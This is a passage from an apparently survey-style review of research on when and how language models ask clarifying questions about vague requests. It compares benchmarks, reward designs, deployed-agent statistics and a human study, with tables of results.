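Su and Cardie also repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. They report that this context widens the gap between recognising ambiguous questions and asking about them, but in their figures it widened for only four of the ten models. With context, no model asked about more of the ambiguous questions, and most asked about fewer. But six models recognised fewer of them too. GPT-4o's recognition fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, so its gap shrank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap widened, as its recognition rose from 54.8% to 64.0% while its ask rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Asking less may have been reasonable, because the passages raised the average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%.

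These are old models, and the newest ones ask more. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents on computer tasks for simulated people who leave some requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Across all agents, the rate was 7.5% on information-finding tasks that also failed with the original request, and 2.9% on the rest. The decision to ask therefore partly tracks how hard the task is, which is different from whether the request leaves something out.

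Asking about the right thing often didn't help either. When an agent's question on an information task targeted an omitted requirement, the final result met that requirement in 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements with the original requests. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated people said 2025 or 2026. The website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. An agent that had looked at the site first could probably have avoided the question.

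### Telling the model what a question costs

How much a question costs also varies. A driver using a voice assistant may prefer one short question to a long answer, while someone in a hurry may prefer a guess. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a policy that reads the cost in its prompt and adjusts. Take the query "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could mean the men's or the women's team. The policy can guess one, give both answers, or ask. Its reward is:

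$$R = F_1 - \alpha\, n - \beta\, w$$

F1 is the accuracy of the final answer on a scale from 0 to 100, n is the number of questions asked (at most one), and w is the number of words in the assistant's answer. The prompt includes α and β, the penalties per question and per word.

Suppose that either asking or giving both answers would raise expected accuracy by 10 points over guessing, and that giving both takes 12 extra words. If the penalty is 2 points per question and 0.7 per word, asking gains 10 − 2 = 8 points and giving both gains 10 − 8.4 = 1.6, so the policy should ask. If the penalty per word is only 0.1, giving both gains 8.8 and is slightly better. If the penalties are 20 per question and 5 per word, the policy should guess, because either alternative would lose more than the 10 points it gains.

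Berant and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B as both the assistant and the simulated user. For each query and pair of penalties, they sampled many conversations and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across the query's possible meanings. They then fine-tuned the assistant on the best conversations that followed that sequence. Without averaging, a lucky guess could get the highest reward, and the model would learn to guess.

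The trained policy responded to the stated cost in the right direction. The table shows how often it asked on AmbigQA, alongside results for two stronger models that received the costs in their prompts but no such training.

| Model | Question costs 0 | Question costs 2 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 43% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |

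Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the penalty for asking rose. When Berant and colleagues tested the trained policy with penalties it hadn't met in training, it asked less as the penalty rose. But those penalties lay between ones it had met, and for them the researchers reported only how often it asked, not whether it asked about the right queries.

The policy was much less reliable on individual queries than overall. Berant and colleagues checked the cases where raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 20 should change whether the model asks. On AmbigQA, the policy made the right change in 45% of these cases, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents, the figures were 62% and 58%. So a policy can cut its questions by about the right amount and still drop many that it should have kept.

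A stated cost could in principle correct for the wrong mix of requests in training. In the worked example, a policy trained where 80% of requests need a question estimates a 95% chance that a flagged request needs one, so its expected gain from asking is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. If only 20% of real requests need a question, the true chance is 53% and the true gain is 0.53 × 0.4 = 0.21, which is less than the cost of 0.25. A developer could give the policy a stated cost of 0.4, and it would correctly stop asking. But the developer would have to know the real share of requests that need a question to choose that number. Berant and colleagues set the share themselves, with two ambiguous queries for every clear one in AmbigQA and equal numbers in PACIFIC.

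They also found that some of AmbigQA's annotated interpretations were implausible, so they kept only queries where Gemini 2.0 Flash's label, ambiguous or not, matched the annotators'. Some of the "ambiguous" questions that models answered directly in Su and Cardie's test may therefore have needed no clarification.

### Fewer questions with the same result

When a request needs clarification, the model still has to decide how many questions are worth asking. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks the user questions before a separate coding agent starts work. Its reward favours questions that are relevant to the task and the user can answer.

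To measure relevance, they had GPT-5 rewrite GitHub issues from SWE-bench Verified so that one to three kinds of information were missing. An agent then attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking anything. Its success rate was 23.7%, down from 43.8% with the full issues. The researchers fitted a model that predicted success from the kinds of information present, then calculated a Shapley value for each kind, which is the average change in the prediction when that kind is added to different combinations of the others. Error details had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098) and expected behaviour (0.057). The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain.

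CLARITI's priorities also conflict with RealSWE's finding that the desired behaviour mattered most for bug fixes. However, Kim and colleagues never removed the problem statement, much of which would count as error information in CLARITI. Developers' prompts nearly always state the problem but rarely the desired behaviour, so CLARITI's priorities may not suit those prompts.

GPT-5 checked each question against both versions of the issue and counted it as answerable if the answer appeared in the full issue but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user can see or copy, such as an error trace or a version number, while unanswerable ones were about things like the order in which internal components run. The full issue only approximates what its writer knew, which could be more or less than the issue contains.

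The reward averages four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\big)$$

The first score is the share of questions that the request hasn't already answered. The second falls if questions resemble one another or would fit any issue. The third is the share of questions that are answerable, and the fourth averages the relevance weights, which range from 0.34 for error information to 0.065 for external references. The scores apply in that order, and a set of questions that falls below the threshold at any stage gets no reward. Otherwise, CLARITI could score well on answerability by asking for information the user had already given.

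The test used 250 shortened issues. GPT-5 played the user, with access to the full issue, and answered a single round of questions.

| Questions from | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | 41.6% | 0 | |

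CLARITI matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. Its lead of 1.2 points is three issues out of 250. It recovered three-quarters of the success lost by shortening the issues. Judging by the share of its questions that were answerable, it got about one usable answer per issue, compared with nearly two for GPT-5, so the answers it got were presumably more valuable. More than a quarter of its questions were about the error, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's.

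Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked more questions, success levelled off and the share of answerable questions fell. They suggest the extra questions add irrelevant text to the agent's context, which offsets the benefit of any new information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* found a similar plateau on customer-service tasks. Success rose from about 15% to over 21% as the limit on questions went from zero to a moderate level, but raising the limit beyond 16 only made the agents take more steps. Neither result accounts for the user's annoyance, which would make the best number of questions lower.

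Without the answerability score, CLARITI solved only 24.4% of the issues, barely more than with no questions. This is limited evidence that answerability matters, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. Answerability alone doesn't determine success, since an early version of CLARITI, before reinforcement learning, had a slightly higher share (38%) but solved only 24.2%, although it asked only half as many questions as the final version.

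CLARITI sometimes asked nothing. It did so on one issue where GPT-5 nano asked only about information already in the request and GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues think this is a by-product of the reward, which penalises bad questions, rather than an explicitly learned policy. Every issue in the test was underspecified, so the results can't show whether CLARITI would also ask nothing when a request is complete.

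### How often deployed agents ask

How often a deployed model asks questions depends partly on its developer's instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts*, which contains the instructions for its Claude apps, has included directions to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification and to avoid asking more than one question per response. A model that had learned to ask first would have had to act against its training to follow these instructions.

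Whether agents ask also depends on the user's instructions. On PersonaCUABench tasks that require an action, agents whose simulated user wanted to review things first asked in 78% of runs, mostly for confirmation, compared with 16% when the user told them to act.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest published data on deployed agents, covering 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. It reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code also asked more often than users interrupted it. In the SWE-chat logs, users stepped in far more often than agents asked, but Baumann and colleagues counted users' corrections as well as their interruptions.

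Anthropic also had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped work, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The 13% is a share of stops, not of requests, so it doesn't measure how often the model asks for clarification. It also leaves out some clarifying questions, because offering a choice between approaches is often a way of asking for a preference the user didn't state.

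Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and sees Claude asking more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect the figures. The data show that a deployed agent asks questions, and asks more when the work is harder, but not whether it learned this from artificial tasks or how many of its questions were worth the interruption.

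## Tests on requests that were vague when written

Natural requests have no answer key, but researchers can partly make up for this by having annotators work out what each request could have meant.

### How a natural test set gets an answer key

The best-known set of this kind, *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), started with 14,042 questions from an existing collection of Google searches. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to each question and, if they found several, rewrote the question once for each answer. The question about Louisville's basketball championships would become one question about the men's team and another about the women's. The answers and rewritten questions serve as the answer key.

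*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) supplies a reference clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. A language model drafted the references, and people revised them where necessary. A tester can grade a model's question by comparing it with the reference, without anyone having to answer it.

Neither key records what the person who wrote the request meant. Suppose a search has four annotated readings, and 90 out of 100 searchers meant the same one. A test with one simulated user per reading gives all four equal weight. A model that guesses the most common reading would then satisfy only one simulated user in four, but 90 of the 100 real searchers. The test therefore overstates the value of asking a question when one reading is much more common than the others.

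Annotators consulting Wikipedia also find interpretations that hardly matter. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) gives the example "Who took control of the Italian government in 1922?" AmbigQA counts this question as ambiguous because both Mussolini and the Fascists are correct, but a modern assistant simply mentions both.

Factual questions also differ from requests for work. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates questions that are visibly incomplete, such as "Who won?", from those that look ambiguous only to someone who knows the subject. It scores the quality of clarifying questions only for the second kind, because the reference clarifying question for "Who won?" would be little more than a request for details. A request such as "Can you book us a table somewhere nice?" is also visibly incomplete. An annotator can look up both Louisville teams in Wikipedia,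 but can't look up the user's budget for the meal.

### Training on real search questions

Zhang, Knox and Choi used these search questions for both training and testing. Their model writes six candidate clarifying questions for each search. One simulated user per annotated answer replies to each candidate, and a second model uses each reply to answer the search. The candidate's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. Training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring candidates. If a search has four annotated answers, a direct answer can be right for only one user and scores 0.25, while a question that leads to the right answer for two users scores 0.5. Direct answers win ties, which discourages needless questions.

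For comparison, they trained the same models with an existing reward model, which ranks the candidate questions without information about what happens next. They suspect that this ordinary kind of preference training discourages models from asking questions. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on AmbigQA's 1,960 test questions.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
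| Always asks, ordinary preference training | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, preferences assigned after the reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, preferences assigned after the reply | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Assigning preferences after the reply scores 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary preference training, but the gain is larger on questions that shouldn't need clarifying. It is about 7 points with every model on the 788 questions that annotators considered unambiguous. On the 1,172 ambiguous questions, it is 2.5 points with Llama 2, 2.9 with Gemma and 5.0 with Llama 3.

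Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another explanation is that the simulated user gives hints. Its prompt contains the expected answer, and the only safeguard is discarding replies that state it outright. A reply such as "the one from the 1990s" wouldn't be discarded, and it would help even if the question had only one reading. Training on outcomes could then teach the model to ask for hints that the person who typed the search couldn't have given, because they didn't know the answer.

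The model that chooses whether to ask loses most of the benefit, and its choices often differ from the annotators'. With Llama 2, it asks for clarification on about 56% of the questions, and its decision matches the annotators' label 53.7% of the time. Asking on the same share of questions at random would match 52.1% of the time, and a separate classifier trained to make the decision matches 59.0% of the time. Always asking would match 59.8% of the time, because that is the share of ambiguous questions in the test set.

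The model does better on another measure, which counts a direct answer as the right decision only if the question is unambiguous and the answer is correct. It scores 61.9%, compared with 57.7% for the classifier and 55.4% for random choice. Zhang, Knox and Choi think the model has learned to ask when a question would help it, which isn't the same as asking when people see an ambiguity. That is a reasonable goal, but its overall F1 score is only 0.9 points above that of random choice.

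In a side experiment, they built two training sets of equal size, one from the annotators' readings and one from the different answers Llama 2 gave when they sampled it repeatedly. After the full training, all three models did slightly better with Llama 2's readings than with the annotators' (28.3 against 25.9 for Llama 2, with smaller margins for the others). So a developer may not need people to list the readings. But the searches in both sets were real, so the experiment doesn't show that artificial requests would have worked as well.

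### Training on synthetic examples

Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, also use disagreement between answers, this time to decide which requests need a question at all. Five language models answer each request, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If group *i* contains a share *p* of the answers, the entropy is:

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The disagreement score is 0 if all five models agree and about 0.50 if one gives a different answer. The threshold for needing a question is 0.45, so one different answer is enough. But a model may answer differently because it is wrong, or because the request allows many good answers. A judge model therefore reads the request separately and looks for missing information. If its verdict conflicts with the one based on the score, a second judge decides. The verdicts conflicted on 52% of the training examples, so the labels depend heavily on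 the second judge.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 examples. For each unclear request, a model wrote three candidate questions and a simulated reply to each. A program then kept the question whose reply brought five models closest to agreement. Yang and colleagues explain the labelling in detail but don't say where the requests came from.

They tested the resulting model, also called CLAIM, on three test sets made by other teams. ClariLM-test is synthetic and comes from a team that includes two of CLAIM's authors. IN3 contains vague task instructions, which Yang and colleagues describe as grounded in real-world use. CLAMBER is a general benchmark of ambiguous and clear questions. The table shows how often each model correctly classified whether a request needed a clarifying question.

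| Test set | Always asking | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | CLAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test | 61.9% | 61.4% | 81.9% |
| IN3 | 88.0% | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| CLAMBER | 50.0% | 54.9% | 65.2% |

Training added 20.5 points on the synthetic set but only 8.3 on IN3 and 10.3 on CLAMBER. On IN3, CLAIM classified 94 of the 108 test requests correctly. A model that always asked a question would have classified 95 correctly, because 95 of the requests need one.

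Skill at choosing what to ask carried over better. An independent model judged whether each question was about the missing detail named in the answer key. On CLAMBER, 63.7% of CLAIM's questions met this test, compared with 33.0% of the untrained model's. The gains on ClariLM-test and IN3 were similar (32 and 33 points). The comparison is rough because each model was scored only on requests where it asked a question. The much larger Qwen3-32B reached 56.4% on CLAMBER without this training.

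Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same base model on IN3's training data. The resulting model got 89.8% right on IN3 but only 56.0% on CLAMBER, about one percentage point better than the base model without fine-tuning. A version fine-tuned on CLAIM's synthetic data, without the reinforcement learning, got 62.0% on CLAMBER. In this case, broad synthetic data transferred better than a narrower dataset that was arguably more realistic.

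Nobody answered CLAIM's questions in any of these tests. Experts and ordinary users also compared its replies with those of other models, in sets of 100, and preferred CLAIM's more than half the time against most of them. They were judging replies to somebody else's request, so they could say whether a question seemed sensible but not whether they would have known the answer.

### A new subject with the same kind of vagueness

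The small model by He, Popa and Danilevsky has the most impressive results on unfamiliar subjects. It is part of a system that retrieves documents before answering, and it decides whether the user's last message needs a clarifying question. For example, if a user has just heard about two credit cards and asks about "this credit card", the system should ask which one.

ClariEdge, a dataset of 3,892 examples, covers Wikipedia articles, technical documentation, finance and government information. Its ambiguous messages are deliberately vague. For some of them, annotators received a category, such as parks, with a list of examples, and wrote a question about "the park" without naming one. A program then added the question to the end of an existing conversation. A language model wrote the other ambiguous messages, and the researchers checked those by hand.

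They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model, Granite 4.0 Micro, and tested it on new examples from the same four subjects, then on banking and telecommunications.

| Model | Original subjects | Banking | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Micro, untrained | 64.2% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.4% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro, fine-tuned | 92.4% | 92.6% | 90.2% |

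Accuracy hardly falls on the new subjects, and He, Popa and Danilevsky take this as a sign that the skill is general. But they made the ambiguous and difficult examples for these subjects by the same process as the training data. The test therefore shows that a model trained on questions about parks can recognise "which one?" questions about banks, but not that it can recognise the other ways in which people are vague. The quality of the model's own questions was less stable than its accuracy. The F1 score for listing the right options fell from 89.7 to 81.6 in banking, though it held at 89.3 in telecommunications.

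The larger models scored low partly because of how the researchers built the test. Its difficult clear examples are messages that a language model wrote to be ambiguous but that people found clear from the conversation. For example, "What are their capabilities?" is clear if the previous message was about bots. Other language models are likely to mistake these messages for ambiguous ones too, and GPT-5.6 Sol recognised only 48% of them as clear. People also found them hard. When two of the researchers separately labelled 80 examples, they disagreed on four, all among the 20 difficult clear ones, so they agreed on 80% of that group. A slightly newer fine-tuned Granite model agreed with the official labels on 96% of such messages. It may have learned the labellers' habits as well as how to recognise clear messages.

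The difficult examples are nevertheless useful in training. Without them, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on such messages fell from 87% to 35%, while the share of ambiguous messages it caught rose from 85% to 97%. The training data still contained 1,800 ordinary clear messages, so to teach a model when not to ask, some of the complete requests in its training set have to look vague.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier test of the same kind in *STYLE*. A small network decides at each turn whether a search system should ask a question or show five documents, and GPT-3.5 writes the questions. They trained the network on three of four datasets and tested it on the remaining one. GPT-3.5 also played the user and answered the questions, with a paraphrase of the wanted document in its instructions. The table shows how often the system found that document within five turns.

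| Held-out dataset | Search without questions | Best prompted model that can ask | STYLE, trained on the other three | STYLE, trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches (ClariQ) | 70.6% | 75.6% | 86.6% | 87.4% |
| Financial customer service (FaqAnt) | 62.0% | 65.8% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| Microsoft help forum (MSDialog) | 63.8% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 64.0% |
| Films and books (OpenDialKG) | 63.4% | 65.6% | 70.0% | 72.7% |

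Leaving out the dataset's own training examples lowers STYLE's score by at most 2.7 points, and on the Microsoft forum it doesn't lower the score at all, but STYLE's advantage over plain search there is only 1.3 points. The forum questions come from people with real problems, and Chen and colleagues treated the reply with the most votes as the wanted document. That reply is probably closer to the asker's intention than an annotator's guess. Asking a question in that dataset tended to push the wanted document about 20 places down the ranking, and STYLE had learned enough from the other datasets to ask very little.

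The network seems to have relied mainly on the search engine's relevance scores for the retrieved documents. Without them, its success on web searches fell from 86.6% to 76.5%. A low score suggests a problem in any subject, whereas the wording of vague requests varies. This may be why the decision to ask transferred better here than in CLAIM, which receives only the request. Chen and colleagues argue that training on varied subjects also matters, but their evidence is mixed. As they trained on one, two and three other datasets, success on web searches rose from 82.9% to 84.9% to 86.6%, but success on films and books fell from 68.0% to 65.8% before rising to 70.0%.

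The datasets also don't have a natural mix of requests. Chen and colleagues removed many clear queries from the web and financial sets, and removed forum questions that a simple keyword search could answer. Between 50% and 60% of the remaining queries in each dataset are ambiguous.

Whether training transfers to a new benchmark can depend on the training method. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained small models to find every valid reading of an ambiguous database question, without asking the user, and then tested them on a different benchmark. The model trained with reinforcement learning found all the readings for 49.1% of the questions. The model trained by imitation did so for 9.1%, no better than the untrained model's 9.3%. It had done well on the benchmark it trained on, but it had learned the structure of those databases and the usual phrasing of the questions.

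### Can a detector recognise vagueness in real wording?

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, tested whether models can detect underspecified questions, separately from whether they ask about them. They gave several open models 855 questions from three existing benchmarks, about half of which were underspecified. The best model, Qwen3-4B, got 71% right, and 77% on 150 other questions that one of the researchers had checked by hand. The researchers left AmbigQA out of the larger set because its annotators had applied inconsistent standards.

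They then ran Qwen3-4B on 3,824 questions from four standard question-answering benchmarks that have no labels for vagueness. The share it flagged as vague ranged from 15.9% in TriviaQA (quiz questions) to 53.4% in FRAMES (questions that take several steps to answer). In every benchmark, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored significantly lower on the flagged questions than on the rest.

These percentages are hard to interpret. If *p* is the true share of underspecified questions, *s* the share of them that the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate, the flagged share is:

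$$\text{flagged} = s\,p + f\,(1 - p)$$

If the detector had been equally accurate on the vague and the clear questions among the 855, *s* would be 0.71 and *f* would be 0.29. It would then flag at least 29% of any benchmark, even one with no vague questions, but it flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA. So either its accuracy differed between vague and clear questions, or its false alarm rate changed with the kind of question. Nobody checked its results on the four benchmarks by hand.

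The detector also seems to confuse difficult questions with vague ones. It flagged a question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The wording is specific enough to identify the composer, Liszt, and therefore his father. The detector's stated reason for flagging the question was that historians dispute the cause of death. Asking the user to clarify wouldn't help, because the user presumably doesn't know the cause either. Mistaking difficulty for vagueness would by itself lower scores on the flagged questions.

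To separate the two explanations, Huang and colleagues had one language model rewrite the flagged questions to make them specific and a different model answer them. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 37.0% to 57.3% on Google searches and from 24.4% to 41.6% on FRAMES. Gemini's rose by about 10 points on the same two benchmarks but fell slightly on TriviaQA. The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what a perfect reply from the user could add, and may overstate even that. The researchers checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a rewrite can narrow the search without using the answer's words, much as the simulated users' hints could.

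Estimates of how common vagueness is depend just as much on the standard. In an earlier Microsoft study, *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 real chatbot queries and found that just over 23% lacked something critical. That is far below the 75% from Kirsten and colleagues, but Herlihy and colleagues counted a query only if it was difficult to answer well without the missing information, and put minor gaps in a separate category.

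They also compared GPT-4's behaviour on those real queries with its behaviour on synthetic ones, which asked for a film, gift or plant recommendation and hid some of the user's requirements. GPT-4 mostly answered both kinds directly, even when critical information was missing. The artificial requests therefore gave a fair picture of how rarely GPT-4 asks questions without extra training to do so. The researchers also tested two remedies, a prompt that encourages questions and a method that picks a prompt for each turn, but only on recommendation tasks with a synthetic user.

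### Which combinations have been tested

The table shows where each test's requests came from and who answered the model's questions. Studies with people are covered under their own heading below, but the last row includes one for comparison.

| Test | Training requests | Test requests | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Knox and Choi | Natural searches | Natural searches | Simulated users | 4.4 to 5.6 points of F1 above ordinary preference training |
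| Yang and colleagues, ClariLM-test | Synthetic set | Artificial | Nobody | Right about whether to ask: 61.4% before training, 81.9% after |
| Yang and colleagues, IN3 | Synthetic set | Described as grounded in real use | Nobody | 78.7% before, 87.0% after; always asking scores 88.0% |
| Yang and colleagues, CLAMBER | Synthetic set | General benchmark | Nobody | 54.9% before, 65.2% after |
| He, Popa and Danilevsky | Artificial | Artificial, new subjects | Nobody | About 55% before, 90% to 93% after |
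| Chen and colleagues | Three search datasets | A fourth, with the mix adjusted | Simulated users | 1.3 to 11 points above the best alternative |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Benchmark questions, some of them natural | Nobody; a rewriter saw the answers | Detector 71% to 77% accurate on labelled questions |
| Herlihy and colleagues | None | Natural and artificial | Nobody | GPT-4 mostly answered directly on both |
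| M R and colleagues | Deleted details | Written by participants for an assigned picture | People | Results closer to the intended picture |

No test in the table uses a model trained on deleted-detail tasks and then given natural requests, with either simulated or human users. Such studies are evidently rare. RealSWE matched its prompts to developers' habits, but its agents couldn't ask questions. CLAIM comes closest. It used synthetic training data and a test set that may be partly natural, but the model's questions went unanswered.

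Testing a model on natural requests with simulated users would be easy. A researcher could take a model trained on tasks with details deleted and run it on AmbigQA with one simulated user for each reading of a question, ideally one who knows the reading but not the answer. No row combines natural requests with answers from the people who wrote them, and an existing collection of searches can't supply those answers, because researchers can no longer ask the people who searched.

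## Studies with human users

To get answers from the people who wrote the requests, researchers have to recruit them. M R and colleagues did this with an assistant they had trained only on deleted-detail tasks and simulated answers, so their experiment tests transfer more directly than any test on an existing collection of requests. (The 451 people who played customers for Zhou and colleagues served to compare simulators, and that study trained no asker.)

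### From photographs to vague requests

The tasks start from photographs in the DOCCI dataset, which have long descriptions written by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, splits each description into single facts and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the background a blue sky?" Of the first 2,000 descriptions, M R and colleagues kept the 479 that contained at least 20 facts. They used 290 for training, 111 for choosing between saved versions of the model, and 78 for testing.

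Gemini first rates the importance of every fact in a description from 0 to 1. A program then deletes between 1 and 15 of the facts and is more likely to delete the important ones. Finally, Gemini rewrites what remains as a request of one to three sentences.

One of the photographs shows a yellow warning sign with a horse and buggy. The rewritten request gives the sign's colour and shape and mentions two birds on a nearby light pole. It omits the horse and buggy, which are among the eight deleted facts and have an importance of 0.9. Someone who wanted this picture would probably mention the horse and buggy first. Deleting the most important facts gives the model useful things to ask about, but people are least likely to leave those facts out.

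The assistant, Qwen3-8B, sees only the request. It asks questions, then writes a full description that an image model can use to draw the picture. Its reward is the share of the deleted facts that a judge model finds in this description. This is the formula from the restaurant booking with equal weights. M R and colleagues also calculated every result using the importance ratings as weights, and the ranking of the assistants did not change.

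In training, the assistant has to ask exactly k questions, one per deleted fact, although it doesn't know k in advance. The algorithm compares attempts at the same request, so an obvious guess that they all include, such as a blue sky, raises every score equally and gives none of them an advantage. Most of the credit goes to questions that recovered more of the deleted information than usual.

Gemini also plays the user and can read the complete description. It is instructed to answer only what the assistant asks and to give one detail if the question covers several. It replies "Ask me about one specific thing" to an open-ended question, and replies that it has no preference if the description doesn't contain the answer.

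M R and colleagues trained one assistant with this patient user and another with an impatient one, which stops after p answers. The probability that it gives at most b answers is:

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{k}\right)^{1.5}$$

With ten deleted facts, the chance that it stops by the fifth answer is 0.5^1.5, or 35%, so most conversations last longer than that.

### Large gains in simulation

The table shows the percentage of deleted facts that each assistant recovered on the 78 test requests. "Fixed" means the assistant had to ask k questions, and "free" means it decided when to stop, up to a limit of 2k. Several of the figures for the fixed-impatient and free conditions are calculated from the differences that M R and colleagues report.

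| Assistant | No questions | Fixed, patient user | Fixed, impatient user | Free, patient user | Free, impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 12.2 | 12.7 |
| Trained with patient user | 13.6 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Trained with impatient user | 18.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 63.1 | 57.7 |

With a fixed number of questions and a patient user, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained assistant did no better than the untrained model, so the gain did not come just from better guessing. The untrained model rarely asked questions when it was free to choose, and it gained little from them when it had to ask.

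Training with the impatient user had no clear benefit. Even when the test user was also impatient, the assistant trained with the patient user recovered slightly more. In the experiments with masked replies, training with a difficult simulated user also did little to prepare the model for that difficulty.

Both trained assistants stopped asking questions too early when they could choose when to stop. With a patient user, the assistant trained with patient users got 1.9 fewer answers per request than when the number of questions was fixed, where the average was about 8.6. The other assistant got 4.8 fewer. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across the four comparisons. Neither assistant had been trained to decide when to stop, since the number of questions was fixed throughout training.

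M R and colleagues also checked whether the assistants had found a trick, such as a broad question that makes the simulated user reveal everything. A judge model examined 667 of the simulated user's answers to each assistant. For the assistant trained with the patient user, the simulated user had volunteered only 1% of the facts in those answers, but the assistant had asked specifically for only 18%. The other 81% came from questions about a general topic, such as the background rather than the colour of the sky. Almost a third of the answers contained two or more deleted facts, although the simulated user's instructions were to give one.

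M R and colleagues conclude that the assistant recovers facts largely by asking for them, which seems right. It also seems to have learned to ask questions about as broad as the simulated user would tolerate, since the simulated user asked for something more specific in response to only 5% of them. Whether such broad questions suit people depends on how easily people can talk about a whole topic.

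### What happened with people

M R and colleagues registered their plan before the study with people. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, an online platform, and analysed 456 rounds by 76 participants. In each round, a participant saw a photograph from the test set and wrote a request for an image as close to it as possible. The participant then answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, and could stop whenever they liked. The image model generated one picture at the end. Each participant did three rounds with the untrained model and three with the assistant trained with the patient user, in random order.

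Participants earned $12 an hour, plus a promised $2 bonus that depended on how closely the pictures matched, though everyone received it. The researchers also lowered the registered minimum session length from 30 minutes to 25, which affected three participants.

Since people wrote their own requests, there was no list of deleted facts to recover. M R and colleagues instead used an embedding model, which turns a text or image into a list of numbers so that similar content gets similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two such lists, sim, is 1 if they point in the same direction. The gain from a conversation is:

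$$\Delta = \text{sim}(\text{final}, \text{reference}) - \text{sim}(\text{initial}, \text{reference})$$

For text, this compares the participant's request and the assistant's final description with the DOCCI description. For images, it compares the pictures drawn from those two texts with the photograph. The table gives the averages per round.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity, text | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
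| Gain in similarity, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Tokens the assistant generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |

Training roughly doubled the gain from the conversation, for both text and images, and participants answered about two fewer questions. This is evidence that the training transfers to real users, because the assistant had learned to ask questions without any human conversations.

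M R and colleagues' main estimates are larger than the unadjusted differences because they adjust for the photograph and the number of questions answered. The adjusted advantage of the trained assistant is 0.0337 for text (95% interval 0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for images (0.0045 to 0.0237). These figures need some care because the assistant affects how many questions people answer. A participant who answered three questions may be typical with the trained assistant but may have given up early with the untrained one. The unadjusted differences, 0.017 for text and 0.0075 for images, are a better guide to what a user gains by switching to the trained assistant. Both are statistically significant, though the interval for text runs from about 0.003 to 0.031.

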